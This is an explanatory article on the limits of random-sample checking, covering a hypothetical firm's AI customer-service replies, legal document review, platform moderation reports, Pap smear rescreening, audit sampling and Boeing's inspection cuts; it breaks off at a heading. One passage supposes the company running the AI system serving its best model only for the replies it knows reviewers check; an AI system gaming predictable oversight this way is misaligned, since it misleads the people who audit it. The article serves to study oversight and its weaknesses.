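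The bound assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they are shown and that the filter was fixed before the check. Both assumptions are easy to break. If reviewers catch at least 70% of the misses rather than all of them, the firm has to divide the bound by 0.7, which raises it from 210 to 300. An engineer who finds a miss in the sample will naturally add a rule to catch similar items. The firm then needs a fresh sample to check the new filter, because the engineer has tuned it to the old one.

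### Document review in lawsuits

In many lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, which for a large company can mean searching millions of e-mails. Under technology-assisted review, software picks out documents that look relevant and lawyers read those, but the rest may go unread. If the software leaves out a relevant e-mail, the other side doesn't get it, whereas an irrelevant one that it includes takes a lawyer only a minute or two to read.

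A validation sample can be used to estimate how many relevant items a filter missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a hypothetical example, which also applies to documents, of a filter that flags 30,000 of 100,000 items. Reviewers check 500 flagged items at random and find 100 relevant, which suggests that about 6,000 of the flagged items are relevant, and at least 4,983 with 97.5% confidence. They also check 300 of the excluded items and find none relevant, so the filter missed at most 853, again with 97.5% confidence. Its recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%, with 95% confidence.

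The best single estimate of recall from the same 800 checks would be 100%, since the sample contained no misses. A lawyer who reported only that estimate would make recall look much better to the other side than the evidence supports. Many summaries add an interval, but it is often approximate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite earlier work by Webber showing that intervals from the usual approximation contain the true recall less often than their stated confidence level.

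Parties can set the target in two ways. A court might care about the absolute amount of relevant material left behind, and a sample of the excluded documents is enough to estimate an upper limit on that amount. A medical researcher screening thousands of studies for a review usually wants to find a certain share of the relevant ones, known as recall, and so needs samples of both the included and excluded studies. Some screening teams use a similar calculation to decide when to stop, reading documents in the order the software ranks them until a statistical test shows that they have probably reached their target.

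The people who mark the sample may also have an interest in the result. The side that holds the documents often doesn't want to hand them over. If its lawyers mark a borderline e-mail from the excluded pile as irrelevant, they withhold it and improve the software's score. Mixing the samples from the two piles and hiding each document's source partly guards against this.

### Automated moderation under the Digital Services Act

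Social media platforms use software to decide which posts to remove. The European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the figures that platforms must report under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Very large platforms report twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

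An error rate in such a report means little without the sampling rule and sample size behind it, or even a statement of which posts the platform sampled. Suppose a platform's software looks at 100 million posts in a month and removes one million. Reviewers check 1,000 of the removed posts and find that 50 broke no rule. They also check 1,000 of the posts left up and find two that should have gone. The platform can now truthfully publish any of these figures:

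| What the platform calls accuracy | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that were right | 99.75% |
| Share of removals that were right | 95% |
| Share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed | 83% |

The estimate of harmful posts left up is also the least certain. Two errors in a sample of 1,000 posts left up suggest about 198,000 harmful posts among the 99 million, but the 95% interval runs from about 24,000 to 710,000. A platform that samples only the posts it removes can't estimate this number.

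Reviewers also need a standard to judge posts against. The European Commission reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions. Most errors are therefore departures from a platform's own rules, so two platforms can treat the same post differently and each count its decision as correct.

Platforms have to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, but outsiders can't check the figures by sampling it. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million records that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The records contain only facts about each decision, such as its grounds, and nobody outside the platform can trace them to the post itself, so a researcher who drew 1,000 decisions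 at random would have no posts to review. The database also lists only posts that a platform acted against, so it can't show what the software let through.

The list also has gaps. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its records arrived more than 30 days after the decision. TikTok's median delay was nearly 18 days. Anyone who sampled one month's decisions at the end of that month would have missed many of them. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at all eight platforms. They also cite earlier studies in which Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their database entries described the same kind of actions as not fully automated. If a platform's records conflict about which decisions were automated, it is unclear which decisions an error rate for automated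 moderation covers.

Appeals provide the most visible figures on wrong decisions, but appealed decisions are not a random sample. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Act took effect, and the European Commission says that platforms reversed 30% of them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content, and in 52% of those about removed posts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

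People mostly appeal when they think a decision was wrong, so both figures probably lie far above the error rate for all decisions. They aren't an upper limit, though, because many users with a good case never appeal, and almost nobody appeals when the software leaves up a post it should have removed. Users pick which cases to appeal, so the appealed cases are a targeted sample. To get an error rate, a platform would have to add a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed, as the firm could with its complaints, and publish both results with the number of posts checked.

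## Errors that sampling catches and errors that it misses

A random sample works well against errors that are frequent, evenly spread, visible to the checker and tolerable for a few days. Suppose the customer-service firm's AI system starts quoting last year's delivery charge in one reply out of twenty. About ten of the day's 200 sampled replies will contain the mistake, and the chance that none will is about one in 28,000. The reviewers have the current charges in front of them, so they notice the mistake. By the next morning the firm can correct the system's instructions, search its log for the old charge and write to the 500 customers who received it. An error in only 1% of replies may take a few days to appear in the sample, but will almost certainly do so within a week.

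Errors that lack one of these features can go on for months while the sample looks normal.

### Rare errors and clustered errors

Suppose one reply a day tells a customer to keep using a heater that the maker has recalled. Like the pharmacy's tenfold dose, each such reply has a 2% chance of being sampled. The chance that reviewers still haven't seen one after 30 days is 0.98^30, or about 55%, and by then 30 customers have received dangerous advice.

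A larger sample helps very little. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply in 30 days, the firm would have to check about 950 replies a day, which would take 48 hours of reading. It would then know that these replies occur, but nine out of ten of them would still reach customers.

Requiring people to read every reply about product safety before it is sent would cover this danger, and would take 15 hours a day for 300 replies. But the firm has to find those replies, and a search for words like "recall" and "fire" will miss a customer who writes that the heater smells odd. This requirement also protects only against disasters that somebody has thought of.

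An automated check can cover all 10,000 replies each day. Suppose it catches 90% of the disastrous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Reviewers then read about 51 replies a day, which takes two and a half hours, and stop 27 of the month's 30 disasters. But they see more than 50 false alarms for each disastrous reply, and somebody still has to sample the unflagged replies to find out what the check misses.

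Errors can also be concentrated in one place. Suppose the firm has loaded the wrong contract terms for one business client, so all 100 replies a day to that client's staff are wrong. On 13% of days the sample will contain none of them. On other days it will usually contain between one and four, which look like ordinary variation. The average number of errors in the daily sample rises from about four to six, so the firm's control chart, which raises an alarm at ten, will do so on only 8% of days. Within a week the reviewers will have marked about ten of these replies as wrong, but nobody will recognise the fault without checking which customers the errors came from.

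Reviewers can record the customer group for every error with almost no extra work. If the firm has 100 groups of this size, the sample will contain two or more errors from the faulty group on 60% of days. When no group is faulty, two errors will still come from the same group by chance about one day in 13, so a pair is a reason to read ten more replies to that group. The firm can instead draw exactly two replies from each group, which takes the same 200 checks and ensures that the sample includes two wrong replies from the faulty group every day.

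Stratifying this way works only for groups that the firm knows about, and a fault might affect a group it did not think to sample separately, such as everyone who paid with a voucher. When reviewers find an error, they should therefore look for its cause and search the log for other replies with the same cause. This search fails if nobody can tell why the system went wrong.

### Expensive errors and concealed errors

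Suppose 199 of the day's 200 wrong replies cost the firm $20 each, and the other one promises a refund of $20,000. That reply accounts for 83% of the day's loss of about $24,000. On 49 days out of 50 the sample won't include it, and the firm will estimate its loss at about $4,000. On the other day it will estimate about $1m. These estimates are right on average over many months, but a manager can't rely on any one day's estimate.

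The firm can check every reply that promises more than $500 and sample the rest, just as auditors check all of the largest items. This works only when the reply contains an amount that software can read before the review. A reply that wrongly refuses a claim promises no amount, and the harm from an insulting reply depends on who receives it.

Someone who hides an error on purpose is harder to catch. If one of 5,000 invoices is false and an auditor checks 60 at random, the chance of drawing it is 1.2%. With ten false invoices, the chance of drawing at least one is about 11%. But if an employee slips in one false invoice a week, each with a 1.2% chance of selection, the chance that at least one is drawn within a year is 47%.

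These odds hold only if the employee can't predict the sample. If he knows that the auditors check every invoice above £10,000 and a few from March and September, he can avoid a check by writing one for £9,500 in June. Similarly, if the company that runs the firm's AI system knew that reviewers read the first 200 replies each morning, it could use its best model for those and a cheaper one for the rest of the day.

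The firm should therefore draw its sample after the day's log has closed, from a copy that the supplier can't alter, and give every reply some chance of selection. Similarly, under American rules for medical laboratories, screeners are not supposed to know in advance which of their slides a colleague will check.

Auditors can miss a fraud even when their sample includes the false record if the culprit has also forged the supporting papers, so they need evidence from outside the company too. If the papers for a sampled item were missing, the AICPA's sampling standard required the auditor to consider whether the reason cast doubt on the honesty of management or staff. Finding a fraud also called for a broader response than finding a mistake, since a person who has forged one invoice may well have forged others outside the sample.

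Software can search all 5,000 invoices for known tricks, such as two suppliers that share a bank account. It will miss a new trick, and a tip-off from a colleague may then be the only way to discover the fraud.

### Missing items and errors that checkers cannot see

Suppose the firm's log omits 500 of the day's 10,000 replies, and 2% of the logged ones are wrong. If all the missing replies are right, the true error rate is 1.9%. If they are all wrong, it is 6.9%. Checking more logged replies does not narrow this range, and the same problem arises with items that a filter discards before people see them.

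Comparing the log with an independent count will show how many replies are missing but not whether those replies were right. If the count draws on the same faulty system as the log, it will have the same gap. The firm can also sample customers' questions and look for the reply to each, which would reveal questions that nobody answered.

Sampling can't catch items missing from the set being sampled, and sometimes those matter most. American doctors screen women for cervical cancer with the Pap smear, a laboratory test of cells taken from the cervix. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report by the CDC, the US public health agency, cites a forecast that 4,900 women would die of the disease that year, most of whom had never had a smear or had not had one for five years. Rechecking smears can't help women who never had one.

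Other errors are in the sample, but the reviewers can't recognise them. Suppose a further 1% of the firm's replies contain a plausible false claim, such as a two-year warranty on a kettle whose warranty lasts one year, and the reviewers have no list of warranties. The true error rate is now 3%, but the reviewers will still find about 2%. With 200 replies, the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 5%, which is wide enough to include the true rate. With 2,000 replies, it runs from 1.4% to 2.7%, so the larger sample makes the firm more confident in a wrong estimate. Reading all 10,000 replies would also give 2%.

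The reviewers need the list of warranties, or software that compares every warranty in a reply with the product database. Either helps only with facts that the firm has on record. To check other facts, an expert could compare 50 of the sampled replies thoroughly with original documents. This takes 25 hours at half an hour each, and the chance that the 50 include even one of these invented claims is only about 40%.

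### The 10% rule for cervical smears

A laboratory screener searches each smear under a microscope for abnormal cells, which can be an early sign of cancer. If she finds any, a pathologist also looks at the slide. Otherwise, the laboratory reports the smear as negative, and normally nobody looks at it again. The abnormal smears she misses are therefore hidden among a very large number of slides that really are negative.

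Heavy coverage of poor laboratory work and lax enforcement by American newspapers and broadcasters in the 1980s contributed to the passage of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, according to the CDC. The resulting regulations limit how many slides a screener may read in a day and require a qualified person to rescreen at least 10% of the slides that a laboratory judges negative, including some from women at higher risk. Laboratories rescreen these slides before they release the reports, according to PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, so a rescreener who finds a missed case can still correct the result.

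A random tenth of a laboratory's Pap slides contains only about a tenth of the missed cases, and rescreeners overlook most of those. In *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001) measured how often rescreeners miss abnormal slides, using data on 25,124 slides from the clinical trial of AutoPap, a machine that examines slides automatically. Manual rescreeners missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. They found 11 cases, which lowered the laboratory's overall miss rate by less than one percentage point. The low-prevalence effect may partly explain the high miss rate, since more than 99% of the slides that rescreeners see are truly negative.

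In Brazil, Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, compared random review of 10% of smears with two alternatives on 6,135 smears. The screeners had found only 71.3% of the abnormal smears and missed about 180, based on the study's percentages. The random review should have included about 18 of these, but it recovered 7. A review of smears from women at higher risk recovered 32. Rapid prescreening, a quick look at every slide before the full screening, recovered 132 and raised the laboratory's detection rate to 92.2%. It took twice as long as the random review and found 19 times as many cases, though about a third of the smears it flagged were false alarms.

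*100% rapid rescreening for quality assurance in a quality control program* reports a similar result from a public laboratory in São Paulo. A quick second look at 2,568 negative smears found 34 with abnormal cells, most of uncertain significance. A full review of a random tenth of the same smears found no abnormal cells.

The rule might still be worthwhile if it exposed careless screeners. Suppose two screeners each read 10,000 slides a year, of which 250 are abnormal. The careful one misses 10% of these and the careless one 40%. A random tenth of their negative slides will contain about 2.5 missed cases for the careful screener and ten for the careless one, a clear difference. But if the rescreener catches only 27% of those missed cases, the laboratory will record an average of 0.7 misses a year for the careful screener and 2.7 for the careless one. The careless screener will have at most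 one recorded miss in one year out of four, and the careful one will have two or more in one year out of seven.

Poor rescreening also makes a laboratory look better than it is. The CDC measures a laboratory by its false-negative rate, the share of abnormal slides it misses. If screeners find 20 abnormal slides and a rescreen finds five more, the rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%. The CDC treated a rate above 20% as a possible sign of trouble and estimated that the lowest rate achievable with manual screening was about 5%. Suppose screeners find only 70 of 100 abnormal slides, and a rescreen of all the negative slides finds an eighth of the 30 they missed. The laboratory will report a rate of about 5%, matching the lowest achievable, although its true rate is 30%.

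In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a CDC advisory committee, the laboratory consultant Gill (2012) wrote, "The worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be." He cited a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 smears in three months, about 3,000 per screener, and reported no errors for 33 of its 65 screeners. If only one in 1,000 smears contained a missed abnormality, a screener would have a clean record about one time in 20. It is hard to believe that half of them had one unless the laboratory counted only the gravest mistakes.

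Laboratories seem to have commonly overestimated how many abnormal slides they found. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009) write in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* that most American laboratories reported finding well over 95% of abnormal slides on the basis of rescreening, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. Laboratories still have weak ways of judging their staff. Goyal (2025) reports in *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* that, in a College of American Pathologists survey, 88.5% of the laboratories that answered the question tracked how often the pathologist disagreed with the screener. Pathologists mostly see slides that the screener has already flagged, so this rate probably reveals little about what the screener misses.

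### What automated rescreening changed

In the AutoPap trial, the machine missed 34% of the abnormal slides on rescreening, compared with 73% for people. It found 80 cases, while people found 11, and it lowered the laboratory's miss rate by 5.7 percentage points, more than a quarter of the total. By these figures, the slides the machine rescreened contained about 120 missed cases and those people rescreened about 40, so part of the machine's advantage came from which slides it covered, or how many. Neither the machine nor people could find a lesion whose cells never reached the slide.

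A study by Timothy O'Leary, a pathologist at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, found that PAPNET, a computerised rescreening system, was only slightly more accurate than manual screening and cost 20 to 30 times as much, according to Relias Media's *Rescreening Pap smears ineffective, study says*. OncoLink's *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears* concluded that such a small gain in accuracy did not justify replacing the 10% rule.

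*Evaluation of Cervical Cytology* (McCrory, Matchar and Bastian, 1999), a review for the US government, reported the view that the 10% rescreen was costly and found few additional cases, but said it might still help laboratories monitor quality. Its cost model favoured improving the first reading of a slide over improving the second. By then regulators had approved a version of AutoPap for the first reading too.

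Better detection also saves fewer lives than the miss rates suggest. With annual smears, the new technologies would detect about four more cancers per 100,000 women over a lifetime, according to Relias Media's *Pap tests don't work as well as many believe*. Cervical cancer develops slowly, so there are usually several chances to detect it. If a laboratory misses a quarter of abnormal slides, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.25³, or 1.6%. That assumes the misses are independent, but screeners may overlook the same small lesion every year. The firm's customers get only one reply each, so reviewers have no second chance to catch an error.

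Britain chose a quick human review of every negative slide over a full review of a tenth of them. Eurocytology, a European teaching site, describes a one-minute look at low magnification and reports that accuracy fell after a reviewer had examined more than 50 slides. Gill doubts that any rapid method reliably improves screening. The Brazilian results are evidence against his view, although they come from a laboratory whose first screening missed a lot.

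Full review of old slides can be worth its cost if the laboratory made enough errors. In 1993 a hospital in Rhode Island reviewed almost 30,000 smears after inspectors found serious deficiencies, and 99.4% of its original results were right. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if 3% of smears are abnormal, a laboratory that called every smear negative would be right 97% of the time. The hospital's error rate also amounts to about 180 wrong results. The CDC nevertheless concluded that such complete reviews are rarely productive.

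In *Final Report to the NHS Cervical Screening Programme*, Turner, Brennan and Dixon (1999) modelled what it would cost Britain's health service to find each additional moderate or severe case. The cost was more than £12,000 if 0.05% of the negative slides were really abnormal, and £332 if 2% were. They warned that a small sample gives only a very uncertain estimate of a laboratory's true rate. For instance, finding one missed case in 200 slides gives a 95% interval of 0.01% to 2.8%, which includes both rates.

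### Planted errors and later complaints

The rescreeners' misses went unnoticed because nobody knew which of the negative slides were abnormal. A laboratory can measure how many abnormal slides its staff catch by mixing in some that it knows are abnormal. The firm can do the same by planting wrong replies. Suppose it plants 20 and its reviewers catch 16, or 80%. If the reviewers find four real errors in a sample of 200, there were probably about five, so the estimated error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. With only 20 planted replies, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which puts the corrected error rate between 2.1% and 3.6% before allowing for sampling risk.

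The firm should spread the planted replies over many days. Twenty in a single day's sample would raise the share of wrong replies from 2% to 11%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all wrong refund amounts, the reviewers may catch them all and still pass every reply that invents a warranty.

Rapid prescreening provides a similar test without planting anything. Suppose the full screening finds 85 abnormal slides, and the prescreening had already flagged 51 of them, or 60%. If the prescreening also flagged nine abnormal slides that the full screening missed, those nine are probably about 60% of the misses, so the full screening missed about 15 in all. This assumes that the two screeners work separately and that slides hard for one are no harder than usual for the other. If some slides are hard for both, the real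 number of misses is higher.

At a Montreal laboratory, Renshaw and colleagues used a correction of this kind on 51,792 smears over 16 months. The laboratory found 85% to 88% of abnormal smears, while individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that range is due to chance, since one screener read only 281 smears, of which perhaps nine were abnormal. Renshaw and colleagues also tested a warning sign that takes less work to measure, the share of smears that each screener reported as abnormal. Its correlation with the screeners' accuracy was 0.83 in the first eight months, but fell to 0.28 in the next eight, when the laboratory was performing better. The firm could compare how many replies each reviewer marks as wrong, but this would probably identify only poor reviewers.

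Open examinations are a weaker test than planted errors because people know they are being tested. American screeners and pathologists must pass a regular test on Pap slides. CAP Today, the College of American Pathologists' magazine, reports that there is no solid peer-reviewed evidence that the test improves patient care. The test may still have driven some of the weakest performers out of screening. About 10% of pathologists who read smears without a screener's help failed on their first attempt.

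Rechecking earlier results in cases that later ended in harm finds errors that none of these checks reveal. The CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists three reviews in which an American state laboratory rescreened smears it had judged negative. Reviewers found abnormal cells in about 0.7% of a random sample, in 1.5% of smears from high-risk patients, and in 13.6% of earlier smears from women who were later diagnosed with advanced precancer or cancer. A slide in this last, targeted group was about 19 times as likely to reveal a miss as a slide in the random sample.

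A reviewer who knows that a patient later developed cancer may be too quick to see abnormality in her earlier slides. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit that matched screening records with the national cancer registry and added two other slides for every one that came before a cancer. Three pathologists then assessed the whole set independently. The audit aimed partly to find out why some of the earlier slides contained no abnormal cells. The screener had read those slides correctly, so the laboratory could not have prevented the error by checking more slides.

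The firm's equivalent is a complaint channel, a link under each reply that lets customers report a mistake. It covers all 10,000 replies, including the ones missing from the log. But customers report only the errors they notice, and someone who was promised too much money will seldom complain. Complaints also arrive after the harm, so they can't be the only safeguard against dangerous advice.

The table gives the chance that the firm's daily random sample of 200 will catch each kind of error. The figure for concealed errors is instead based on the auditor's sample of 60 invoices out of 5,000.

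| Type of error | Does random sampling catch it? | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, evenly spread and visible | Yes, usually within a day | Sample, then correct the cause | Customers receive wrong replies until the correction |
| Rare and disastrous | 2% chance on the day | Full review of high-stakes subjects; automated checks of everything | Covers only foreseen dangers; many false alarms |
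| Clustered in one group | Appears in the sample on 87% of days, but looks like ordinary variation | Sample every group; search for replies with the same cause | The firm may not know the group or the cause |
| One item carries most of the cost | 2% chance on the day | Full review above a set amount | Some costly errors have no amount attached |
| Concealed | 1.2% chance for one false invoice | Unpredictable samples; targeted checks; outside evidence | New tricks and good forgeries get through |
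| Outside the list | Never | Independent counts; complaint channels | Two records can share a gap; many customers stay silent |
| Invisible to the checker | Never, whatever the sample size | Better information; automated comparison with records; planted errors to measure what checkers miss | Nobody can look up or plant an error that nobody has thought of |

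## How sampling rates fall under cost pressure, and rules that hold them up

Most remedies for the errors a sample misses require more reviewing, and the customer-service firm already pays for ten hours of it a day. At $1.50 a check, its 200 checks cost $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year. A manager who has to cut spending will find this an easy place to start, because going from 200 checks to 100 has no visible effect. Replies go out just as fast, and customers complain no more than before.

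Evidence can justify a smaller sample. The 1989 military standard allowed reduced inspection only after ten accepted batches and ended it after one rejection. Boeing did something similar on its 787. Mechanics who join the wing to the body measure small gaps at 120 bolts so that the factory can make a shim, a thin piece of metal, to fill each gap. They used to do this with hand gauges and a ledger, and an inspector checked the work. According to Gates, in *Boeing revamps quality control* (The Seattle Times, 2019), Boeing replaced the gauges with an electronic ribbon that records each measurement. Inspectors kept checking every aircraft until the data showed few defects, and only then moved to occasional checks.

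Cost can also be a legitimate reason to check fewer items. The firm may decide that a precise error rate isn't worth $300 a day, as long as it accepts that it will know less. Problems arise when people cut checks to save money and then describe the smaller sample as sufficient, or the drop in errors found as an improvement.

### Working back from an affordable sample

An auditor is supposed to choose the tolerable misstatement and confidence level first, then calculate the sample size from them. If the fee covers only 40 items, he can instead start from 40 and look for assumptions that produce it. In the British regulator's test case, a £31.5m balance required 79 items. The auditor could cut that to 40 by raising the tolerable misstatement from £1.2m to about £2.4m, lowering the confidence level from 95% to 78%, or claiming that his other audit work would catch 77% of the material errors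 that the sample misses. Any of these assumptions may be right for some client, and the finished working paper looks the same whether he chose them before or after the sample size.

*Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors* (Farewell, 2001) describes a 1990 experiment in which Kachelmeier and Messier tested whether auditors work backwards from a sample size they already have in mind. One group of auditors chose a sample size by intuition. Another group supplied only the inputs to the AICPA's formula, without knowing how it combined them, and the researchers calculated the result. The calculated samples were larger than the intuitive ones. Kachelmeier and Messier concluded that auditors who use the formula themselves change the inputs until it gives the number they had in mind.

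The AICPA revised its sample-size formula in 1999. *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance* (Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen, 2001) tested the new version on 149 experienced auditors and found that they still worked backwards from the sample size they wanted. The new formula also gave significantly smaller samples than the old one, and these were no longer larger than the samples auditors chose by intuition. Whatever the AICPA's reasons, the revision brought its method closer to what auditors were already willing to do.

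Both experiments inferred the habit by comparing groups. Farewell recorded it directly, by having auditors from Grant Thornton work through the same case on software that logged their steps. About 30% of them went back and changed the inputs to alter the sample size. The share was similar whether they used their own firm's formula or the AICPA's, so practice with a formula did not prevent the habit. An auditor who has tested more controls should need a smaller sample of the balance, but this relationship disappeared after the auditors made their changes.

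Grant Thornton required a written justification from anyone whose sample size differed from the formula's by ten items or more. That rule could not catch an auditor who changed the formula's inputs, because his sample size then matched the formula's.

These auditors were working on a written case with no fee at stake, so the experiments show the influence of a familiar number more than the effect of a budget. Working backwards can also enlarge a sample if the formula's answer seems too small to the auditor. Elder and colleagues conclude in a research review that auditors may underestimate risks so that they can do less testing, but they warn that some of the studies predate current standards.

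The customer-service firm can make the same mistake without any formula. Suppose its manager can pay for 50 checks a day. If a sample of 50 contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 6%, so he writes into the firm's policy that 6% is tolerable. The sample size now meets the policy, but nobody asked whether 600 wrong replies a day would be acceptable.

### Reading fewer errors found as fewer errors made

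The number of errors reviewers find depends on how many replies they check and how carefully, as well as how many are wrong. Suppose the firm halves its sample three times while its true error rate stays at 2%. The table shows a typical result at each stage, with the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Replies checked | Errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4.5% |
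| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |

The system still sends 200 wrong replies a day, but with 25 checks a day, reviewers will find no errors on three days out of five. A manager who sees only the middle column will think the system has become perfect and may stop checking altogether.

The same thing happens if the firm keeps its 200 checks but gives reviewers half the time for each, which saves five hours a day. If reviewers then notice 60% of the errors instead of 95%, the reported error rate falls from 1.9% to 1.2%, and the firm's control chart would show this as an improvement. To tell a better system from worse checking, the firm needs evidence that doesn't depend on its reviewers' ordinary work, such as planted errors or a second person who rechecks some of the same replies.

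### Boeing's plan to inspect less

In 2019 Boeing had just over 3,000 quality inspectors in the Seattle area, who signed off each of the tens of thousands of jobs that go into an aircraft. Gates reported that the company planned to cut about 450 inspector positions that year and perhaps as many in 2020. On some work, inspectors would check one part in every 100 or every 1,000 instead of every part. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice president of quality, had spent more than 32 years in the car industry and wanted mechanics to build every part right the first time, which was much the same advice Deming had given managers. Boeing was also redesigning parts so that workers could not connect them wrongly, and introducing wrenches that signal when a nut is tight enough.

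The plan was also meant to cut costs. An internal document told managers to explain that if mechanics verified their own work, nobody would have to wait for an inspector.

Gonzalez-Beltran argued that inspection was "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects, which matches Juran's old figure. That is a good reason not to rely on inspection alone, but reducing inspection can still let many more defects through. Full inspection at that rate misses 13% of defects, while checking one part in 100 with the same skill misses about 99%. Unless later checks make up the difference, mechanics would have to make 87% fewer defects for the aircraft to be as good as before.

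Boeing's chart showed 20% fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017. A 20% fall would leave about six times as many defects in the finished work as full inspection did. This comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because the chart covered whole aircraft and the new tools may have done much better on the jobs that inspectors stopped checking. The 787's shims are therefore a better argument for sampling than the company-wide average.

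The 20% drop in recorded defects may not have been an improvement. If inspectors had caught 87% of defects in 2017 and only 70% in 2018, recorded defects would have fallen by about 20% with no change in the mechanics' work.

### Defects that nobody records

Inspectors and their union, the International Association of Machinists (IAM), said something like this was happening. Several inspectors told a union meeting in December 2018 that managers had pressed them to have defects fixed without writing them up. Two inspectors who spoke to Gates anonymously gave similar accounts. One said engineers could overrule a defect report, so some inspectors no longer thought it worth writing everything down. The union believed managers were using the lower defect count to persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, that Boeing could drop inspections.

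The union and the inspectors had jobs to protect, but the FAA had upheld a whistleblower's complaint about Boeing's electrical workshop in Everett, Washington. After inspectors there gave final acceptance to some wire bundles, employees reworked the wiring to fix defects without recording it. The FAA had upheld a similar complaint earlier. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases of people not following procedures. The cases prove that some defects went unrecorded, but not how many or that anyone hid them to cut inspections, so they prove less than the union claimed.

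Unrecorded defects do more damage when an organisation uses the records to decide how much to check. A manager who fixes a fault without recording it saves an hour of paperwork that day, but he also makes the process look stable, so the organisation removes the inspector who might have found the next fault. Similarly, a reviewer at the firm might correct a wrong reply and mark it as right because his team has an error target. Customers would not be harmed that day, but the firm would soon decide it could manage with fewer reviewers.

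Schedules add to the pressure. In May 2024 Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff, and only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards. The survey appears in *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a memorandum by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The regulator was then limiting 737 MAX production to 38 a month, compared with 52 a month for all 737s in 2018.

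### A failed audit

Boeing already had a sampling system, called Process Monitoring, for jobs that inspectors no longer checked one by one. Auditors from a separate department picked jobs at random and watched the mechanics do them. Gates's *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* reports their findings from the last three months of 2018 on the 747, 767 and 777. These jobs connected the aircraft's components electrically, so that static or a lightning strike could pass safely through the metal frame and out at the wingtips or tail. The auditors watched 1,200 of the 60,000 jobs, and 93% passed, below the 95% Boeing required.

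About 84 of the 1,200 sampled jobs were therefore faulty, or 7%, with a 95% interval of about 5.6% to 8.6%. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because if only 5% of all the jobs had been faulty, fewer than one in 500 such samples would have been this bad. At 7%, about 4,200 of all 60,000 jobs were faulty, with an interval of about 3,400 to 5,200. The auditors sampled 2% of the jobs, so they saw only about one in fifty of the faulty ones. The rate may also have been higher on unaudited jobs, since mechanics could see when an auditor was beside them.

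Even the 95% standard would have allowed 3,000 faulty jobs in three months. Boeing's spokesman replied that later checks on the assembly line made sure every finished aircraft met its design. He also said the audit had worked as intended by finding a problem the company could now correct.

Each stage of checking can end up relying on the next one. In early 2024, FAA auditors saw a mechanic mark a measurement as done although the layout of the floor had stopped him from taking it. He explained that someone would check it at the final door inspection, according to a Senate memorandum.

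After the failure, Boeing's rules required full inspection of these electrical jobs until ten aircraft in a row met the standard. Boeing was finishing a 777 every six working days and a 747 every forty, so ten 777s would take 60 working days and ten 747s would take 400. But the rule depended on honest records. If inspectors recorded only two faulty jobs in three, a true fault rate of 7% would appear as 4.7%, and the aircraft would pass.

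### Putting the inspections back

Gonzalez-Beltran said in 2019 that the FAA endorsed the changes. The FAA's spokesman said only that the inspection requirements had not changed and that the agency would monitor Boeing's progress. Between 2017 and 2021, according to the Senate memorandum, the FAA rejected Boeing's attempts to let unauthorised staff perform quality inspections. One FAA official said the agency didn't mind who did the inspections as long as somebody did them, but that the people newly given the job were less skilled than the inspectors they replaced.

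The union also won Boeing's agreement to let full-time union representatives see data on the jobs where it was removing inspections and propose restoring those inspections. In May 2021 IAM reported that these representatives had helped restore inspections of thousands of precisely drilled holes the previous autumn, and that the company had recalled many laid-off inspectors.

Sources disagree about how far the cuts went. The Senate memorandum and a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell to the FAA (Cantwell, 2024) both say Boeing eliminated 900 inspectors in 2019 and 2020. Boeing says it never reduced those posts and reinstated any checks it had removed, according to *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work* (Gates, 2024). The union's account shows some layoffs, but the pandemic led to job losses across the company in 2020, so it is unclear how many came from this plan.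 Boeing's regret over how it removed checks is clearer. Its senior vice president of quality, Elizabeth Lund, told accident investigators that the company was undoing much of the programme and that she didn't think it had properly considered all the risks.

### The door-plug accident

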